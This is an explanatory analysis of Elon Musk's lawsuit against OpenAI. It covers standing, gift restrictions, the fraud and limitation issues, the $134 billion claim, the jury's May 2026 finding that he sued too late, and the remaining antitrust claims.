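Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew the case on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a second in federal court in August. He claimed that he had given money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source, and that Altman and Brockman had deceived him about their plans for a for-profit company.

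Neither side sued over the unpaid part of Musk's $1 billion pledge. OpenAI's counterclaims instead accuse him of unfair competition and interfering with its business prospects. The pledge therefore mattered mainly as evidence of Musk's motives and credibility, while the payments were relevant to almost every legal question.

OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to reject four claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (deception by someone with a special duty to the victim) and unjust enrichment. She refused on 15 January 2026. She had to interpret the evidence in Musk's favor when deciding the request, so she found only that he had enough of a case to go to trial.

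### Whether Musk could sue over money he gave through others

A claim for breach of charitable trust accuses a charity of using a gift for something other than its agreed purpose. To bring it, Musk needed standing, the legal right to make that claim. OpenAI argued in its October 2025 motion that he had not made any cash donations to it. Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org owned the money by the time it reached OpenAI, and Musk had received his tax benefits for giving it to them. OpenAI said that if anyone had created a trust, it was those three organizations.

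OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 appeals court decision. Philip Pinkert had paid into a donor-advised fund at Schwab and sued over its fees. The court ruled that he lacked standing because he had kept no right to advise on the money that went to fees. OpenAI took this to mean that donors who give up ownership also give up the right to sue.

Gonzalez Rogers read the case more narrowly. Pinkert had sued his own fund over its fees, while Musk was suing the charity that received the money over its conduct. Musk was also relying on his right to advise the funds to support OpenAI, which he had kept and used. She wrote that ruling otherwise would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

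OpenAI also argued that Musk would have lacked standing even if he had paid it directly, because California requires a donor to keep some right to reclaim the property. Musk had disclaimed any such right. Gonzalez Rogers, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, relied instead on a 2005 case in which a donor had endowed a professorship of heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university failed to appoint anyone qualified, and a California court let the donor sue. Gonzalez Rogers also cited the third edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, which lets the creator of a charitable trust enforce it. The previous edition had ruled this out, and OpenAI said no California court had adopted the change.

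Other lawyers thought donors had fewer rights. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Lichtenberg shortly before the trial that donors who dislike how a charity spends their money can generally do nothing but stop giving, unless someone lied to them when they made the gift (*‘He wanted to be CEO’*, 2026).

Without this ruling, Musk's trust claim would have excluded the whole $38 million and rested only on four Teslas and his time, advice and reputation. OpenAI answered that the cars had gone to the four employees Musk chose, and that nobody can hold a person's time or reputation in trust.

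### Whether the gifts had a specific purpose

If a donor gives a hospital money for its general purposes, the hospital must spend it on its charitable work, but under the *Restatement* the gift creates no separate trust. If the donor gives the money for medical research, the gift does create a trust, and the hospital cannot spend the money on a new car park.

Musk testified that he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said that his gifts were for general purposes. Its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no donations with restrictions of this kind, and Musk, who had access to those records, did not object. The only restrictions his lawyers could identify restated commitments in OpenAI's public documents.

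Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a condition on a gift can create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does. For example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though such research is part of the hospital's ordinary work. There was evidence on both sides about whether Musk had attached his two terms, so she left that factual question for trial.

Musk's claim was possible under her ruling but still not easy to prove. OpenAI's founding documents would have read the same whether or not he had attached conditions, so they are weak evidence that he did. OpenAI had also argued that Musk could not bind the donor-advised funds, which were free to ignore his advice, and that the funds had added no restrictions of their own. Gonzalez Rogers did not directly explain how Musk could attach a condition to a grant he could only recommend.

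### The halt and the rent as evidence of trust

Musk based his fraud claim on two messages from September 2017. Altman told Musk that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Zilis reported that Brockman wanted to continue with it and that Altman was happy to do so. OpenAI called these expressions of feeling, not promises. But in private notes that November, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they were running a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive.

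Musk also had to show reliance, meaning that he believed the assurances, acted on them and was reasonable to do so. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped the quarterly payments in August 2017, a month before the assurances, and had testified that he suspected that year he was being "swindled". If he had already stopped paying and did not believe his co-founders, their assurances could hardly have persuaded him to pay.

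Musk used the rent payments to argue the opposite. He kept giving until 14 September 2020 and testified that he agreed to continue once he "understood what the forward structure was". Gonzalez Rogers found a real dispute about whether Musk had relied on the assurances, because he gave millions after receiving them.

The rent payments suggest that Musk had not broken with OpenAI completely, but they do not show that he believed what Altman and Brockman had told him. According to his state-court complaint, one of his own companies had leased the building, so the rent was due whether or not he trusted them. He also never restarted the quarterly payments, which he had tied to his co-founders' commitment. Still, if he had been convinced that he was being swindled, he would probably have looked for a way out of the lease within three years.

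The dates also limited how much money the alleged fraud could have cost Musk. By his own schedule, he gave about $10.5 million of the $38 million after Altman's message. He gave the rest before he received the assurances, so they cannot have been his reason for giving it.

Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, so the jury never had to weigh any of this as part of a fraud claim. Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed about half of his original 26 claims and set others aside for a second phase. Lichtenberg therefore overstates the late change when he reports that Musk dropped 24 claims at that point.

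### The deadline for suing

California gives people three years to sue for fraud from when they discovered the facts or should have. Musk sued in August 2024, so his fraud claim would fail if he knew the facts, or should have known them, before August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, so the cut-off for that claim was August 2022.

| Date | Event | Distance from the August 2021 cut-off |
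|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect his co-founders | About 4 years before |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary | Almost 3 years before |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary | 2 years and 5 months before |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | About 2 years before |
| 14 September 2020 | Musk makes his last rent payment | 11 months before |
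| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest a further $10 billion | 17 months after |

Musk did not reply to the draft terms. When OpenAI announced the subsidiary, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. OpenAI argued that he therefore knew about the for-profit company by 2019 and had taken steps to protect himself.

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the full extent only in 2023, with Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", but the subsidiary capped profits at more than $250 billion, and OpenAI moved all its staff and almost all its intellectual property there. The court found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer. Musk could therefore reasonably argue that he had known about the subsidiary without understanding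 what it meant for the nonprofit, and Gonzalez Rogers left the question to the jury.

The rent payments helped Musk much less on timing than on reliance. Even if he trusted OpenAI completely when he made the last one, he still had to explain why he had no reason to investigate over the next 11 months. In September 2020 he had publicly written that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and it is hard to see how he could have said that without some reason to investigate. For the unjust enrichment claim, OpenAI argued that the two-year limit began to run no later than the last payment and so expired by September 2022.

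### The unpaid pledge at trial

Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, questioned Musk about the pledge on 29 April 2026, his second day of testimony. "You didn't contribute a billion dollars to OpenAI, did you?" he asked, according to Bloomberg. Musk pointed to his reputation and ideas and said, "Without me, it would not exist," before conceding that he had paid $38 million. He also complained that Savitt had designed the questions to trick him.

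Musk may well be right that his name helped OpenAI recruit staff and attract donors, but his answer did little to help his legal case. OpenAI had argued that his reputation could not be trust property, and Gonzalez Rogers had said in January that his unjust enrichment claim did not concern his services.

OpenAI argued in its motion that, legally, Musk had donated no cash to it. At trial, its lawyer Savitt accepted that the money came from Musk and stressed how far it fell short of $1 billion. The two arguments are compatible, since the first concerns who owned the money and the second who paid it, but the second was much easier to explain to a jury.

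Altman told the jury he had felt that Musk "had abandoned us, not come through on his promises". Vinod Khosla, whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, had said in a March interview with Fortune that Musk promised OpenAI a billion dollars but "reneged because he wanted to be in control, as far as I can tell", according to Lichtenberg.

Khosla's opinion adds little evidence. He admitted he "wasn't privy" to the founders' arguments, and he had a large investment to protect. He also treated the whole $1 billion as Musk's personal debt, although Musk had offered only to cover what others did not give. He said Altman had "no other source" of money, but other donors had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in 2018.

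### From $38 million to $134 billion

Musk sought as much as $134 billion, roughly 3,500 times what he had given. He based the claim on the defendants' alleged gains rather than seeking a refund. A court that finds unjust enrichment can make defendants hand over what they unfairly gained, even if it far exceeds the original gift. Musk treated his donations as seed money for the business OpenAI had become. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), and $134 billion would be about 27% of that.

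It is hard to determine how much of OpenAI's later value came from Musk's early support, because its staff built the products and investors supplied far more money than he did. The trial reports by Bloomberg and Lichtenberg give the total but not the calculation behind it, so readers cannot use them to check the share that Musk's side assigned to him.

OpenAI challenged the claim in its motion, arguing that nobody had expected Musk to receive anything in return and that a donor who expects a substantial benefit has not made a charitable gift. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the expectation of payment matters when someone seeks compensation for services, whereas Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken the terms on which it took his money. By the trial, Musk wanted any award to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. This answered the complaint that he was trying to profit from a donation, but it did not justify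 the amount he sought.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

In April both sides had agreed to an advisory jury and a separate hearing on remedies (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). An advisory jury recommends findings, but the judge decides. The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties.

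The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours on 18 May and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

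The American Bazaar gave the three cut-off dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two fit a three-year limit for the trust claim and a two-year limit for the unjust enrichment claim. The third is presumably for the claim against Microsoft, since it falls three years before Musk amended his complaint in November 2024.

Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, wrote that the jury had found OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "not liable" for breaching a trust. That wording makes the verdict sound broader than it was. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder noted. They did not decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his $38 million, whether OpenAI had broken them, or what share of OpenAI's value, if any, came from his gifts.

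The verdict does not settle when Musk stopped trusting his co-founders. The jurors could have based it on his suspicions in 2017, the announcement of the subsidiary in 2019 or his remark about Microsoft in 2020. They could have reached it without accepting OpenAI's account of the halt in his payments.

### The planned appeal and the remaining claims

Musk responded that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only open question was when. "I will be filing an appeal with the Ninth Circuit," he wrote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Decoder's headline presents the appeal as already under way, but its article reports only that he plans to appeal.

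An appeal would be unlikely to succeed. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the date by which Musk should have known was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said successful challenges to this kind of ruling are very rare.

The second phase of the case mostly covers antitrust claims, which concern competition in the AI industry rather than Musk's donations. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, observed that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition between AI companies would make the antitrust claims harder to prove. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that by 10 July Musk had won an order that could let the court consider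 his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. That order appears to be the latest significant step in the case as of early December 2026.
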